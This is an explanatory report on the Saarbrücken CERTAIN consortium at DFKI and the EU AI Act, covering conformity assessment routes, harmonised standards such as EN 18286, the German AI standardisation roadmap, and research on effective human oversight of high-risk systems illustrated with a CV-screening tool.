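# CERTAIN at DFKI and the EU AI Act: compliance guidance, standards and policy work

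## What CERTAIN is and how the AI Act uses standards

The Center for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN) is a research consortium in Saarbrücken, Germany. It has several partners but is legally part of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit public-private research company with several sites. It studies "Trusted AI", meaning AI systems that come with guarantees about how they function. This is also a legal matter in the European Union. Under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024, companies may sell certain AI systems only after an assessment against requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.

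CERTAIN states four goals: to research the trustworthiness of AI; to work with industry, standards bodies, politicians and social groups on certification requirements, trust labels and AI literacy; to connect Europe's fragmented research on trustworthy AI; and to keep its partners and the public informed, for instance through conferences and workshops. The consortium describes its growth in phases, first as a regional focal point and then as a "European lighthouse center", and hopes eventually to federate several such centres.

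In 2026, CERTAIN's Advisory Board consists of Kristian Kersting, Philipp Slusallek and Verena Wolf. The Executive Board consists of Kevin Baum (ethics and human oversight), Joshua Berger (science communication), Sabine Feld, Simon Ostermann (interpretability of language models) and Patrick Schramowski (technical safeguards and verification).

A project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme is also called CERTAIN, short for "Certification for Ethical and Regulatory Transparency in Artificial Intelligence", but is separate from the Saarbrücken consortium. It began in January 2025 with 20 partners in ten countries, according to *Building Trustworthy AI*, by the EIT, the EU's innovation institute.

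### From a broad requirement to a test

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems if they meet a set of requirements. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to learn that they are talking to a machine. The remaining systems face hardly any rules. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under separate provisions that depend on their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

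An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first involves products that have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an outside body to check it. The second involves sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

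Articles 9 to 15 hold the requirements for high-risk systems:

- Article 9: a risk management system that runs through the whole life of the AI system
- Article 10: quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, including a search for bias
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic logging of events
- Article 13: instructions and information for the organisations that use the system
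- Article 14: effective human oversight
- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 17 also requires the company itself to run a quality management system. The Act calls this company the "provider" and an organisation that uses the AI system a "deployer".

None of these articles sets a threshold. An engineer can't test a system against the word "appropriate", and the accuracy a tumour detector needs has little bearing on the accuracy an exam-marking tool needs. In product law, the EU has long handled this problem by having legislators write the essential requirements and standards bodies write the technical detail. The European Commission restated this principle for the AI Act in a draft request to the standards bodies in January 2025.

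The process started in 2023, when the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrotechnical matters, to write standards for the Act, which was still a proposal. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, lists the ten areas the request covers. Eight follow the subjects of Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements.

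JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards body, in Germany DIN or its electrotechnical counterpart DKE. Commission officials attend the meetings and can point out where a draft departs from the law, but they do not write the text.

Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that maps each legal requirement to clauses of the standard. The citation gives the standard legal effect by creating a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a system built to the standard as meeting the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, the presumption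 moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who can still show that a system breaks the law. The Commission therefore slightly overstated the effect when it described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant" in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

The clearest example so far is EN 18286, a standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. An older international standard, ISO/IEC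 42001, also covers AI management, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match Article 17 and asked for a new standard.

Standards are voluntary. A provider may show that its quality management satisfies Article 17 without using EN 18286, but it then has to make the full case itself, without the presumption of conformity. For some systems, the choice also affects who carries out the assessment. Because standards matter this much in practice, it also matters who writes them and how openly. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this issue with the Commission in November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

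### The two routes of Article 43

Every high-risk system under Annex III needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Article 43 provides two routes. In the first, internal control, the provider does the assessment without anyone from outside the company. Its staff check that the quality management system complies with Article 17, examine the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

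In the other route, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It may demand access to the training and test data, ask for further tests or run its own, and examine the trained model if those steps are not enough. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically.

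The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the original text of the rule. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, changed the part on products; it appears as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union. Together they produce this division:

| System | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or notified body, as the provider chooses |
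| Biometrics, where these do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including employment | Internal control |
| Products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I, Section A) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added |
| Vehicles, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery (Annex I, Section B) | No procedure under Article 43; sectoral law is to take over the requirements |

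"Harmonised standards" are European standards written at the Commission's request, and common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt itself as a substitute.

For biometric systems such as face recognition, then, a provider needs the voluntary standards for Articles 9 to 15 before it can assess its own product under Article 43. EN 18286 does not help much here, because it covers the provider's organisation. A similar condition applies to manufacturers whose sectoral law lets them skip the outside check if they follow standards. They keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

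The product route has drawn criticism. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at the German Accreditation Body mapped the sectoral procedures. They found that many include no audit of the provider's quality management, although such audits are central to the Act's own notified-body route. The Omnibus has since largely addressed this by adding an assessment of quality management to the sectoral procedures. A second objection still applies. If a product's own law requires no outside check, an AI safety component in that product is not high-risk under the product route, even where the AI makes the product more dangerous.

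For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the more obvious worry is that providers assess their own compliance. Article 43 empowers the Commission to require assessment by a notified body for systems in these areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### A CV-screening tool, from classification to declaration

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III covers recruitment systems, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool is presumptively high-risk. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify, but its provider would have to document that judgement and register the system in an EU database.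 The ranking tool isn't exempt because it profiles people, and under Article 6 an Annex III system that does so is always high-risk.

The company now works through Articles 9 to 15. Its risk analysis will probably rank unfair rejection among the main risks, since the tool was trained on past hiring decisions and may reproduce their biases. Article 10 requires the company to examine its data for bias, but the company still needs to know how to measure bias and how much is too much.

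The same tool can fail one plausible fairness test and pass another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 35 of the women are qualified. The tool shortlists 30 men and 21 women, all of them qualified. Women have a lower selection rate, 21 per cent against 30, a ratio of 0.7. But the tool shortlists the same share of qualified men and qualified women, 60 per cent (30 of 50 and 21 of 35). If the label "qualified" comes from biased past decisions, these equal rates are weaker evidence of fairness. Articles 9 to 15 do not settle which measure is right. A harmonised standard can at least specify how a provider chooses a measure, what data it uses to compute the result and what it must document. Without a standard, the provider has to make and defend these choices alone.

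To test for ethnic bias, the company may need data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted, allows the company to use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are insufficient. The company must also secure the sensitive data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

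The remaining requirements are more routine. The tool has to log its operation, and the instructions have to state its accuracy and known limits. Recruiters must be able in practice to understand a ranking and overrule it. All of this goes into the technical documentation, for which smaller companies may use a simplified form. The company can follow EN 18286 for its quality management system and benefit from the presumption of conformity.

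Because employment is one of the areas under internal control, the company then carries out the assessment itself. If the tool passes, the company signs the EU declaration of conformity, a legal statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements and that the company takes responsibility for this. It then affixes the CE marking, registers the tool in the EU database and may start selling. After a postponement, these duties apply to Annex III systems from December 2027. No outside expert needs to see the tool before it goes on sale, though authorities can inspect it later. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the tool continues to learn after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

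### Where a research centre can contribute

Research centres have no formal part in this procedure, but parts of it depend on knowledge they produce, most basically methods. Somebody has to work out which measures of bias suit which decision, how to test whether a model stays accurate when its inputs change, and what an explanation must contain before a recruiter can use it to overrule a ranking. Several of CERTAIN's researchers work on such questions, in areas including interpretability, robustness and verification. The consortium is also affiliated with Z-Inspection, a process in which assessors develop scenarios of a system in its social setting to find ethical conflicts.

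Researchers can also help draft standards, which is perhaps where they can have the most influence, since a method that enters a cited standard reaches every provider who follows it. They take part as individual experts, in Germany through DIN or DKE. Universities and institutes rarely budget time for this work, but the EU subsidises some of it. StandICT.eu, a programme for experts in international standardisation, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 people.

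Companies may also need training and advice, because internal control depends on the skill of the people who perform it, and a small software company may have nobody who has ever assessed a risk management system. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association, ends with an offer of consulting and in-house workshops on the subject, so a research centre that gives advice is also entering a commercial market. Advice is difficult to combine with formal certification, because Article 31 bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence. CERTAIN's goals also include trust labels. A provider could include a label or a test report from the centre in its technical documentation as evidence, but neither would carry a presumption of conformity or replace a notified body's certificate.

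## 2020 to 2024: the German standards roadmap and the founding of CERTAIN

Germany began planning AI standards before the EU had proposed a law on AI. In its AI strategy of November 2018, the federal government made "setting standards" one of twelve fields of action, and the federal economics ministry commissioned DIN and DKE to draw up a roadmap. They published the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* in 2020 and a second edition in December 2022. CERTAIN opened in September 2023, after both editions had been published, so any contribution it made to the roadmap must date from the implementation phase that followed.

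### The two editions

Some 300 experts worked on the first edition for about a year. Their seven working groups covered basic topics, ethics, quality and certification, IT security, industrial automation, mobility and logistics, and medicine. They found more than 70 gaps where AI needed new or revised standards. A steering group of twenty people then agreed on five general recommendations with the heads of the working groups:

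- data reference models, so that AI systems from different companies can exchange data
- an umbrella standard for the IT security of AI
- a quick initial check of whether a system could endanger fundamental rights at all
- a national programme for testing and certification under the name "Trusted AI"
- an analysis of use cases, to find out which standards industry needs

The initial check resembles the AI Act's later sorting of systems by risk, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The "Trusted AI" programme responded to a lack of reliable quality criteria and test procedures, which DIN and DKE saw as a threat to the industry's growth. It was meant to develop reproducible tests for reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety as a basis for certification. DIN and DKE hoped it would be the first certification programme of its kind in the world, but acknowledged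 that much of the research was missing, including the quality metrics the tests would need.

For the second edition, more than 570 experts worked in nine groups. Six topics continued from the first edition: basic topics (now including ethics), security and safety, testing and certification, industrial automation, mobility, and medicine. The new topics were financial services, energy and the environment, and "sociotechnical systems", meaning the way people and organisations work with AI. A draft of the AI Act now existed, and one of the experts' tasks was to identify the standards it would need. According to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*, the results were also meant to prepare a globally recognised seal of approval for trustworthy technology.

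The second edition has six overarching recommendations:

- a conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI that works across all sectors
- data infrastructures and standards for data quality
- attention to humans as part of the system throughout the life of an AI system
- rules for assessing medical AI that continues to learn
- best practices and safety evidence for AI in mobility
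- common data standards and modelling techniques for efficient and sustainable AI

### What the roadmap recommended on testing and certification

DIN and DKE called the certification programme their top priority. They argued that a claim of trustworthiness is worth little without good test methods, and that buyers need reliable evidence along the whole supply chain, because one company's product often contains another company's AI.

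Under the proposal, the standards bodies would first settle what the programme covers, which criteria a system must meet, what counts as evidence and how to test. The programme would certify individual AI products and systems as well as the management systems of the companies that make them. It would also fit into existing international rules for certification bodies, so that an accreditation body could check the certifiers and other countries could recognise their certificates.

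DIN and DKE asked the federal government to fund this work, including the time of experts who sit on committees. They also wanted money for research on four problems:

- uncertainty in neural networks
- explainability and transparency
- the development and certification of test tools
- the composition of test results, which matters when a product consists of several separately tested parts

They proposed that the national standards organisations run the programme jointly with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority.

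DIN and DKE wrote that the draft AI Act "requires" a certification programme of this kind, which was too strong, at least for the law the EU eventually adopted. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance and need no certificate, though they could still use the programme's test methods.

DIN and DKE also recommended public support for shared collections of test data, including synthetic data for situations too rare to appear in real data, and they wanted tools that find the subsets of data on which a system performs worse. A skin cancer detector, for example, might do well on average but poorly on dark skin.

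A medical AI system can improve with every new patient, but a conformity assessment examines one fixed version. Repeating the full assessment after each update would make such learning impractical, so DIN and DKE recommended a process for validating updates and releasing the improved system without starting again. They proposed testing this in a publicly funded project on medical imaging, cancer detection, intensive care and sepsis. The AI Act has since eased part of the problem by exempting changes planned in advance.

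For mobility, the roadmap recommended that developers give independent third parties the evidence they need to check a system's safety. The amount of evidence would depend on the risk of the application and on how much remaining risk society accepts. Human oversight raised more basic questions, such as how much transparency is enough and for whom. DIN and DKE wanted standards on these points in time for the Act. They also wanted more people from science and civil society on the committees, so that the groups were better balanced.

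They also saw practical risks in the draft law. A manufacturer of medical devices might have to hire two notified bodies if its usual one could not also assess AI. There might also be too few notified bodies if the transition periods were too short.

### DFKI's part in the roadmap

DFKI was prominent in both editions, mainly through Wolfgang Wahlster, its former head and by then its chief executive adviser. Wahlster chaired the steering group of the first edition and published both editions with Christoph Winterhalter, the chairman of DIN's executive board. DIN (2021) also lists Jana Koehler of DFKI as a member of the steering group.

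In May 2021, three federal ministries replaced the steering group with a coordination group, which was responsible for the content and direction of the second edition. DIN lists Antonio Krüger as its member for DFKI and Wahlster as its member for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts that the federal research ministry had started. Two more DFKI researchers, Georg Rehm and Kinga Schumacher, were among 24 experts who supported the coordination group. The second edition lists eight people from DFKI as authors, including Wahlster and Krüger, and five others as further members of the working groups.

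Maximilian Poretschkin from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and Daniel Loevenich from BSI headed the working group on testing and certification, so DFKI's involvement does not make the certification programme a DFKI proposal. The coordination group and the heads of all nine working groups then adopted the recommendations by consensus.

The clearest personal link to CERTAIN is Christian Müller of DFKI, who co-headed the roadmap's mobility group with Simon Burton of Fraunhofer. CERTAIN's early website lists a Christian Müller, almost certainly the same person, as the centre's co-head. Philipp Slusallek, Kevin Baum and André Meyer-Vitali, who also had leading roles in the early centre, are not among the roadmap's contributors. A Lena Marie Budde contributed for the environmental association BUND, and CERTAIN's first team included a Lena Budde, but the similar names alone don't show that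 they are the same person.

### From the roadmap to the committees

DIN reported on the implementation of the second edition in a brochure, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), with versions dated 22 April and 4 December 2024. In December, DIN counted 122 needs for action, of which 88 concerned standards, 14 research and 9 legislation. By then it had recruited 346 AI experts, up from 247 in April. Of the 346, 85 joined standards committees and 261 other groups, such as those that write DIN SPECs.

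A small group can write a DIN SPEC fairly quickly because it does not need the broad consensus required for a full standard. It can later serve as the basis for a standard, but by itself it creates no presumption of conformity. Several of the new projects match the research problems in the certification recommendation. DIN SPEC 92005 covers uncertainty measurement in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92001-3 covers explainability, and DIN SPEC 92006 sets requirements for AI test tools. No project on DIN's list obviously matches the problem of composing test results. Other projects cover fairness in financial services, the monitoring of AI systems while they run, and AI in railways. DIN also listed new committees on AI in medicine and in non-destructive testing, and a user group on putting the AI Act into operation.

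There seems to have been less progress on the certification programme itself. In December 2024, DIN listed only two activities under this recommendation. One was ISO/IEC 42006, then a draft international standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. It covers how certifiers examine a company, and only indirectly whether a particular product works. The other was AICRIS, a project that DIN also listed under the recommendations on medicine and mobility. So two years after the roadmap described the programme as ready for immediate implementation, Germany had new specifications for parts of it but apparently no general scheme for certifying AI products.

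German proposals have to reach JTC 21 to affect the AI Act's standards. DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* names the DIN/DKE joint committee on AI as JTC 21's German "mirror committee". According to DIN (2023), the committee dates from 2018, became a joint body of DIN and DKE in 2021 and has more than 100 experts. It also mirrors the international AI committee of ISO and IEC and has a working group on AI quality and test procedures.

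A mirror committee discusses European or international drafts and agrees on a German position. It then sends delegates and experts to the meetings (DIN, 2019). Experts who do not travel can still contribute through the mirror committee. For example, a researcher with a new way to measure a neural network's uncertainty could first help write a DIN SPEC and then propose the method to the joint committee. If the committee agreed, its delegates could take the proposal to JTC 21, where they would have to convince the other countries.

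CERTAIN's researchers could have taken this route, but a limited search of the public record found no evidence of CERTAIN or its staff holding a seat or contributing a draft or comment in JTC 21 or the joint committee. They may still have contributed, since the search did not cover JTC 21's membership lists or the author lists of the DIN SPECs. DFKI's *CERTAIN* says the centre develops "methods and standards for Trusted AI", but this description is too general to be evidence of committee work.

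### The founding of CERTAIN

DFKI set up the centre through a research project, ToCERTAIN, short for "Towards a Centre for European Research in Trusted Artificial Intelligence". The European Regional Development Fund and Saarland's economics ministry funded the project. DFKI's *ToCertain* gives a grant number but no sum, and leaves the project's duration blank. It lists a conference paper from July 2026, which suggests that the project was still active then or had only recently ended. DFKI justified the project by saying that industry was asking for certification and for AI with guarantees, which research could not yet supply. The roadmap had described a similar gap.

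CERTAIN launched on 19 September 2023 at Saarland University, as part of the first "Trusted AI Day". DFKI's announcement, *CERTAIN* (2023), gives the main goal as technology that guarantees that an AI system performs exactly as its designers intended. Slusallek, the founding director, said, "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics." The regional funding also shaped the plans. DFKI promised to turn research into start-ups with Triathlon, the university's network for entrepreneurship, and Jürgen Barke, Saarland's minister for research and innovation, hoped that the state would become the focal point of Trusted AI research in Europe.

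The centre also sought partners in nearby France. Voisins Nachbarn's *Le DFKI, partenaire de confiance de l’IA européenne* (2023), a French report on the launch, presented the launch as a continuation of DFKI's cross-border work. On CERTAIN's early website, DFKI published a statement of support from Lionel Scremin of IRT SystemX, the French research institute that coordinated Confiance.ai. Scremin described Confiance.ai as the largest technological research programme in France's AI strategy and expected the cooperation to produce solutions ready for use in industry.

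BSI's representative, Vera Sikes, voiced the agency's support on the same website, saying that responsible use of AI depends on independent and verifiable confirmation that a system is secure and trustworthy. DIN and DKE had wanted BSI as joint manager of the national certification programme, but Sikes's statement did not give CERTAIN a role in such a programme. BSI and IRT SystemX were among the centre's first partners, along with Saarland University, Fraunhofer and the Max Planck institutes on the campus.

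Baum became head of CERTAIN on 1 December 2023. He is a computer scientist and philosopher who studies how transparency and explainability can make machine decisions fairer and more accountable. He kept his post as deputy head of DFKI's department for neuro-mechanistic modelling. According to DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre*, the centre is also a contact point for standards bodies in the Greater Region, the border area around Saarland, Luxembourg and Lorraine. Müller served as co-head and Meyer-Vitali as principal investigator; neither is on the centre's boards in 2026.

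DFKI initially promised a good deal on certification. In the launch announcement, it called the need for certificates or seals of quality a particular focus, and on the early website it said it aimed to provide "guarantees and certifications for AI systems in specific use-cases". This aim was narrower than the roadmap's programme for all sectors, and perhaps more realistic, since the right tests depend heavily on what a system does. Baum pointed to another difficulty, which is that researchers do not yet understand well which desirable properties of AI are compatible. A certificate that covers several of these properties has to settle the trade-offs between them.

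The announcement did not name a certification scheme, a standard or a date for a first certificate. It also did not mention the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. By June 2025, DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2025) described the objective as putting certification and testing procedures into practice, with partners from science, business, politics and civil society collaborating on standards, methods and tools.

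## 2024 and 2025: CERTAIN's guidance on testing and compliance

When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, it set out what high-risk systems had to achieve, but no harmonised standard specified how to test for it. In 2024 and 2025, CERTAIN's staff published an overview of existing standards and tests and contributed to research on human oversight. The centre also showed some of its techniques at a trade fair, announced a training programme and held an event for local companies. Most of this work helps companies understand the requirements or choose a test, but does not give them a finished test procedure.

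### Meyer-Vitali's overview of standards and tests

André Meyer-Vitali, a computer scientist then on CERTAIN's Executive Board, wrote a four-page article on the AI Act and standardisation for the German journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*. It came out on 23 April 2025, according to CERTAIN's *Board member André Meyer-Vitali publishes overview of the standardisation landscape*. He starts by explaining that engineers largely understand how to analyse symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, but that their methods are of limited use for systems that learn from data. The behaviour of these systems depends partly on chance during training, so nobody can fully predict it.

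Meyer-Vitali defines trust as the willingness to expose oneself to the actions of someone or something one cannot directly control. Trust therefore involves uncertainty and risk. For example, a recruiter who could verify every ranking would not need to trust the ranking tool. People trust a system more if it seems competent, well-meaning and honest, but this impression can be wrong. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it does what people require of it or what its makers promised. "Trust calibration" is Meyer-Vitali's term for bringing the impression into line with the facts. A test that lowers trust in a poor system is therefore as useful as one that raises trust in a good system.

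He then lists standards and schemes that new test methods could build on, including:

- international standards on IT security evaluation (ISO/IEC 15408), AI terminology (ISO/IEC 22989) and AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)
- the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and the OECD's reporting framework for developers of advanced AI
- BSI's criteria for AI cloud services and a test catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS
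- commercial and professional schemes, such as the testing services of the inspection company DEKRA and the ISTQB certificate for people who test AI
- the German standardisation roadmap

These items serve very different purposes, and Meyer-Vitali does not match them to the articles of the Act. A provider would still have to work out which items help with which requirements.

Meyer-Vitali's main finding is that no single set of criteria exists for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. The European Commission's expert group on AI had published a broad list of questions, ALTAI, but an auditor cannot formally check the answers. He says common criteria are difficult to set because AI is harder to generalise about than other products and people often disagree on the ethical, social and political questions involved. He wants general criteria with additions for particular fields, such as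 medicine or mobility. EN 18286, the standard that followed in 2026, covers a company's quality management, so it does little to fill this gap.

Meyer-Vitali also argues that one test before sale is not enough. AI systems contain modules and libraries from many suppliers, and he wants developers to check these continuously, along with the tools they use to build and run the system. For example, the supplier of a CV-ranking tool might update the library that extracts text from PDFs. If the new version misreads a common CV layout, the rankings change even though the ranking model stays the same. Such an update may be too small to require a new conformity assessment, but regular tests could catch the problem.

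Frequent testing is expensive, so Meyer-Vitali suggests automating part of it. Software can calculate metrics, collect data and help write the report, while people supervise the process so that the certificate is credible. He also calls for national and international bodies authorized to issue these certificates. Certification would be voluntary for most Annex III systems.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires the fundamental rights impact assessment, but Meyer-Vitali places it in Article 27 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That GDPR article requires organisations outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU when they process personal data under the regulation, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Interpretation of Art 27 representative liability under the EU GDPR*. Meyer-Vitali may have confused the two laws because the AI Act's assessment complements the data protection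 impact assessment in Article 35 of the GDPR.

Because of the error, a reader who follows the reference will not find out who has to do the assessment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, public bodies and private providers of public services must do one if they use an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. Organisations that use AI for certain decisions on credit and insurance must do one too. A city administration that ranks job applicants with AI would need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The city would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, whom this affects, what harm could result, how people will oversee the tool and what happens if something goes wrong. It would then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

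Meyer-Vitali also writes that Article 9 obliges both providers and deployers to run a risk management system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, correctly treat Articles 8 to 15 as duties of the provider and Article 26 as the source of the deployer's duties. Meyer-Vitali's summary of the requirements omits Article 13, on information for deployers, and the Omnibus has since made some of his dates out of date. The article is still a useful guide to the standards landscape, but a company should rely on the Act itself for its legal duties.

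### Four kinds of guarantee

CERTAIN organises its technical work around four kinds of guarantee. It presented an example of each at Hannover Messe 2025, an industrial trade fair, but describes them only briefly (CERTAIN, 2025). CERTAIN did not connect the examples to articles of the Act, so the last column of this table is an interpretation that neither CERTAIN nor any authority has endorsed.

| Guarantee | Aim | Demonstration | Requirement it could help to evidence |
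|---|---|---|---|
| By design | Build in verifiable safety and fairness from the start | Content checkers screen training data | Article 10 (data) |
| By tools | Test reliability and robustness systematically | Tests check whether a generative AI system's output is admissible | Articles 9 and 15 (risk management; accuracy and robustness) |
| By insight | Make critical decision processes visible | Visualisations and explanations of a system's decisions | Articles 13 and 14 (information; human oversight) |
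| By interaction | Improve the system with human feedback | A user changes parameters and sees new predictions | Article 14 (human oversight) |

Each technique would supply only part of the evidence. A content checker might remove offensive text from training data, but past hiring decisions can favour men without containing any offensive text, and Article 10 requires the provider to look for that kind of bias too. A recruiter who can change a parameter learns how sensitive the ranking is, but Article 14 also requires that she be able to disregard or reverse the result. None of the demonstrations obviously helps with logging or quality management.

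"Guarantee" is also a strong word for these techniques, because filters and tests can miss things, and CERTAIN's description of the demonstrations does not include error rates. A mathematical proof would come closer to the usual meaning of the word. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes another DFKI project, VeryHuman, which pursues such proofs for the movements of humanoid robots. But a proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and engineers still have to check that the model matches the machine.

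In June 2025, DFKI stressed that developers should make guarantees an integral part of a system's design, with robust, fair and comprehensible architectures. It also said that users should be able to understand and correct the system.

### Human oversight as a worked example

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, but it does not define "effectively". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition shortly before the Act became law. Its seven authors come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, and include Kevin Baum, the head of CERTAIN. The ToCERTAIN project paid for part of the work, but the paper is not an official position of the centre.

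They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
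- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The fourth condition is separate because a responsible person can still have bad aims. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions may have the power, knowledge and self-control to make the results worse.

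For example, a recruiter who oversees the CV-ranking tool has causal power if she can move a rejected candidate onto the shortlist and her change takes effect. If her manager routinely ignores such changes, she only appears to have a choice.

Epistemic access is harder. She needs to know what kinds of mistakes the tool makes and to see the CVs as well as the scores. But she cannot tell from any single application that the tool shortlists a smaller share of women than of men, so she also needs figures for the whole group.

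Her self-control may fail after several hours of checking rankings that nearly all look right. Sterz and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for further information. This is especially likely with a reliable system, because it makes sense to pay attention to other tasks when errors are rare.

Her intentions may also conflict with her role. As an HR manager, she is supposed to invite only the best candidates, but as an overseer she may need to invite people the tool ranks lower, in case the ranking is unfair.

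Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, grouped under the technical design, the person and the working environment. Based on several of these factors, the company could train the recruiter on real errors, give her enough time and show her the tool's ranking only after she has formed her own view. Making her accountable may make her more careful, but if she has to write a report whenever she overrules the tool, she may stop overruling it.

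The four conditions also help organise Article 14(4), which lists what overseers must be able to do. Overseers need causal power and self-control to override an output or stop the system, and epistemic access to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as uneven because it contains both a concrete stop button and a vague duty to enable understanding. It also singles out automation bias among many psychological problems, and does not mention that overseers may need to understand the system's inputs. The article barely covers intentions, the remaining condition.

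The definition is less helpful for deciding whether a company passes. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. They hoped their framework would help standards bodies and courts, but anyone who writes a test from it still has to set a threshold.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the psychologist Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar of BSI, and Baum compare two approaches to testing. In one, an auditor uses a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but a recruiter overseeing an AI system can pass every check and still miss most errors.

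The alternative is an experiment. A company could mix 20 rankings it knows to be wrong into a batch of 200 and count how many the recruiter catches, and how many good rankings she changes. This measures oversight directly, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not carry over to another workplace or a new version of the tool. There may also be no agreed answer on whether a ranking is fair. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

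Automation bias is particularly difficult to test for. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that it is hard to prove the bias affected a decision when nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. They recommend that harmonised standards refer to the latest research on it.

Baum's later work has focused on the overseer's place in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a "gate" from a "switch". A recruiter is a gate if no invitation can go out until she clicks "approve", and a switch if the tool sends invitations by itself and she can step in. Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the sense of Article 14 means being a switch who is prepared and able to intervene, so clicking "approve" hundreds of times without thinking does not qualify. One person can hold both roles, but she is then checking a process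 she is part of, so someone more independent should also review the results.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum co-authored, describes how an organisation could divide this work. For the CV tool, the recruiter would correct individual rankings, a developer would look for patterns over days or weeks, and a compliance officer would enforce legal requirements. The developer could spot the gap between men and women that the recruiter cannot see. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is easier to measure than a person's intentions.

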